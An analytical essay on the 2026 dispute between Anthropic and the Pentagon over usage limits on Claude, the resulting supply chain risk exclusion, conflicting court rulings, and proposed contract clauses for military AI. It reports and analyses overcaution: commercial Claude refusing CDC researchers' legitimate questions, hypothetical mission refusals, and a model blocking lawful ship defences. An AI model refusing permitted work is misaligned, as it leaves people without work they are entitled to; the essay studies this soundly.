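A limit trained into a model still applies when the model runs on a classified network with no outside connection. The model may refuse a request when nobody at the supplier can override it. It may also refuse work that the contract allows, as many cyber defenders have found. However, the military can test for such refusals in advance, because a stored copy of a model doesn't change.

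A supplier's control over updates and access matters most when it runs the model on its own servers, because it can change the model or cut off access within hours, as Anthropic did after the June export order. If the military holds its own copy, the supplier can only withhold the next version, and the commander still has a working model, though it will become outdated.

The limits that caused the dispute were in the contract. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon used Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national security customers. Anthropic couldn't see the military's prompts or technically enforce its usage policy, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model it had delivered. To change Claude Gov, it had to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers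 tested before use. But Anthropic had trained the model, and that became the central issue in one of the two court cases.

### How the dispute developed

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. It had also given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, with the usage limits already in force.

Those limits still allowed a lot of military work. The policy for Pentagon users permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, and RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) adds weapons development. The military cyber agent would probably break the rules of Anthropic's civilian access programme, but it could have been acceptable under the Pentagon policy. The targeting tool could have been acceptable too, because a commander approves each strike.

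That autumn the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform. It told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy. His AI strategy ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. The clause permits whatever the law doesn't forbid, so it is a weaker limit than it sounds, because the human judgment standard for autonomous weapons is Pentagon policy, not law.

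Relations worsened after US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. While talking to a software vendor, an Anthropic executive had reportedly questioned Claude's use in an operation that RedState identifies as the Maduro raid. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The first threat implied that Claude was a danger to the military, even though the second implied that it was essential.

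Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The Iran war began a day later, and US forces reportedly used Claude in it.

On 3 March Hegseth formally excluded Anthropic under two laws. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with the company, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." They never reached a deal, and on 9 March Anthropic sued in California and Washington.

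### What the two courts decided

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on 27 August. On 25 September the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which uses the Pentagon's new name. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined him, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

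| Question | California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Which law did Hegseth use? | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can create the risk? | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier mean harm? | Yes | No |
| Did the Pentagon properly consider milder measures? | No, it only asserted that none would work | Yes, it could choose a clean break |
| Did it punish Anthropic for its public statements? | Yes | No, it acted over a contract term |
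| Did it owe Anthropic a hearing first? | Yes | No, a chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Exclusion upheld |

The two laws are worded similarly. Section 3252 covers the risk that an adversary may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Lin held that this language is aimed at covert acts, and that a company doesn't become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms.

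Section 4713 ends its similar list with "or otherwise manipulate". Katsas read "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On this reading, Anthropic manipulates its product by deliberately training Claude to refuse some tasks, whatever its reasons. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions".

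Henderson argued that "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts, because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, she warned that the majority's reading would let the government exclude any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction in good faith. The article's own example is an online software company, which could also count as a risk because it can cut off customers who don't pay.

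The majority's textual argument is reasonable, since Congress wrote "any person" in one law and "an adversary" in the other. But Henderson is right about the consequences. Every major developer trains its models to refuse something, so the definition does little to separate a dangerous supplier from an ordinary one.

### Which refusals counted

Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the court's majority relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and on Anthropic's assertion that a possible military operation would violate its terms of use.

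Lin's order describes what appear to be the same incidents and makes them look less serious. The researchers worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude instead of Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the second incident, the Pentagon's records didn't show whether the executive had doubted Claude's abilities or the operation's legality, and Anthropic did nothing to stop the operation.

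Neither account describes Claude Gov refusing a military task, but the health agency's experience supports part of the Pentagon's argument because it shows that ordinary safeguards can unintentionally block legitimate government work. That risk is a good reason to test a model before relying on it, though it does little to justify excluding the model's maker after the problem has been fixed.

The judges in Washington also worried about unpredictability. At the hearing in May, Judge Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. Replacing it with a competitor's model would therefore not solve that problem.

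### Where the cases stand

The courts disagreed about intent because the laws differ, but that difference doesn't explain their disagreement about free speech. Lin pointed to a post in which Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and to criticism in a Pentagon memo of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The D.C. Circuit said the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years and acted only when the company refused a contract term.

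The contract dispute explains well enough why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but not why Hegseth told military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. The government conceded in California that he had no legal basis for that order. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the narrower exclusion, so its explanation is more plausible for that exclusion than for the whole campaign against the company.

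The exclusion doesn't ban Anthropic from the rest of the government. Mondaq explains that contractors have to remove Anthropic's products only when a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing, and that the ban covers only work on the contract. By 19 October the Pentagon hadn't posted the formal order it needs to apply the exclusion broadly, according to Steptoe. Lin's injunction against the other designation remained in force, and the government's appeal was still open in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

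On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. By early December, no decision had been publicly reported.

Such requests rarely succeed, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) gives this one better odds because of the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects a rehearing, pointing to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch.

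### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's best argument is about accountability, since voters can remove a president who misuses the military but not a company's chief executive. If every supplier writes its own rules, a commander who uses software from five companies has to follow five private rulebooks as well as the law.

It is also not always clear what a supplier's rules forbid, and soldiers may have no time to discuss them. Suppose a ship's defences use a model to identify incoming missiles and fire at them automatically. If the model treats this as forbidden autonomous warfare and refuses, the crew could die.

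Michael said in a court declaration that, at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders proposed that the Pentagon call them in real time to request an exception. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any role in operations beyond its usage policy. But even if Anthropic meant the offer as a concession, no crew can call a company during a missile attack. Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief supporting the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to this kind of operational uncertainty.

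This argument is much stronger against trained refusals than against contract terms. Anthropic's two exceptions couldn't have stopped the ship's guns from firing, because the company had no way to enforce them. Accountability is also a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, which Lin's ruling leaves it free to do. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the move.

Anthropic's best argument is that a manufacturer knows where its product fails. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. A commander who ignored that warning would be relying on Claude for a task its developer considered it too unreliable to perform.

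The argument about surveillance is different because the worry is partly that Claude would work too well. Anthropic believed that AI makes surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For example, a police officer may lawfully read one person's public posts, but a model could read the posts of everyone in a city and list their friends, habits and political views. A promise to follow the law offers little protection if lawmakers never imagined such a search.

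However, poor reliability isn't a permanent reason to refuse, since models improve. Anthropic also said that dropping its limits would contradict its founding values, so better test results might not have changed its answer. Anthropic may be right that the law has gaps, but it has no democratic mandate to fill them.

A private contract is a poor way to fill gaps in the law. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised Anthropic's concerns. If one of them agrees, the Pentagon can use a different model for the surveillance Anthropic objects to. Excluding Anthropic also leaves open whether that surveillance should be legal. Congress could settle that question for every supplier, as the Senate committee's defence bill would do for human judgment over weapons.

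Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) describes the dispute as an apparent return to the tensions between the Pentagon and an AI developer over Project Maven. Public rules take time, so until Congress acts, contracts will have to set some of the limits on military use of AI, even though they bind only the companies that sign them.

### What other developers accepted

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Lin's order mentions the deal briefly and doesn't set out its terms, but it quotes a leaked memo in which Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". Amodei was criticising a rival that had just won business his company had lost, so his description is weak evidence of what OpenAI accepted.

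Hegseth's January policy is better evidence of what the Pentagon now asks of all its AI suppliers. It covers every contract for AI services, so OpenAI, Google and other developers should face the "any lawful use" clause in new agreements. His remark about other vendors suggests that they didn't object to it, but he was negotiating at the time and had reason to make Anthropic look isolated. Some employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

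A model may refuse lawful requests even if its supplier has accepted the clause. If OpenAI's safety layer can block requests, a commander could meet more refusals during a mission than under Anthropic's unenforceable contract terms. Such a layer could also count as manipulation under the D.C. Circuit's reading. A buyer comparing the two companies would therefore need to test both models as well as read both contracts.

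### Clauses to settle before deployment

A military and its supplier can avoid much of this conflict by settling a few questions before anyone depends on the system. The table shows terms they might agree on for the targeting tool, with illustrative numbers.

| Clause | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Named uses | What the system may do, including borderline cases | It may rank targets for an officer but not send strike orders |
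| Refusal testing | Which tasks the military tests, and how many refusals it accepts | No more than 1 refusal in 1,000 permitted tasks |
| Notice of updates | When the supplier may replace the model | 60 days' notice, and the old version stays until the new one passes |
| Fallback | What staff use if the model refuses or the supplier withdraws | A second model, and officers who practise working without either |
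| Disputes | Who decides before, during and after an operation | A joint panel beforehand, the commander during, an independent reviewer afterwards |

Naming the uses is the hardest part, because phrases like "fully autonomous weapons" don't settle the cases people argue about. The supplier and the military should work through examples such as the ship's guns and record whether each use is allowed. They can then enforce many exclusions by limiting the model's access to tools. If the military never connects the targeting tool to the software that sends strike orders, the model can't launch a strike, so the exclusion doesn't depend on the model refusing. The military controls that connection, so the supplier gets no veto during a battle. However, the supplier has to trust the military to leave the connection out, or ask for an independent inspection.

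Restricting a model's tools wouldn't work for surveillance, where the forbidden use may need the same tools as the permitted one. A model that can search foreign messages can usually search American ones too. Because the supplier often can't see the prompts, the contract could require a record of every search and let a cleared inspector check a sample.

Refusal testing has to be extensive because even rare refusals add up over a mission. Suppose the military cyber agent makes 50 requests to its model during a mission, and the model refuses 1% of requests at random. The chance of at least one refusal is then 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. To be 95% confident that this chance is below 1%, testers would need to run about 15,000 realistic requests without a single refusal. Real refusals tend to cluster around particular subjects, so a smaller test that concentrates on those may find most of the problems,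 but the agent still needs a fallback for the ones it misses.

The fallback clause should also stop a supplier from using access as leverage. The supplier could agree to keep the existing version running for six months if a dispute arises over money or policy, the same period the Pentagon gave itself to replace Claude. In return, the military would accept that the supplier may decline to provide the next model.

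If the supplier and the military disagree during an operation about what the contract allows, the commander's interpretation should apply, because nobody else can decide in time. The supplier would need something in exchange, such as a full record of the decision and the right to end the contract if an independent reviewer finds a breach. That remedy comes too late for anyone killed in a wrongful strike, so the worst uses should be prevented by not connecting the AI to the tools they require, instead of being left to a dispute clause.

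The "any lawful use" policy makes all this difficult, because it leaves Pentagon officials little room to agree to a list of excluded uses. A supplier could instead state which uses it has tested and refuse to vouch for the rest. The Pentagon could still decide how to use the model, but an officer who put it in an autonomous weapon would have been warned in writing. That might have partly settled the argument over weapons, where Anthropic's main complaint was reliability, but it would have done little to settle the one over surveillance.
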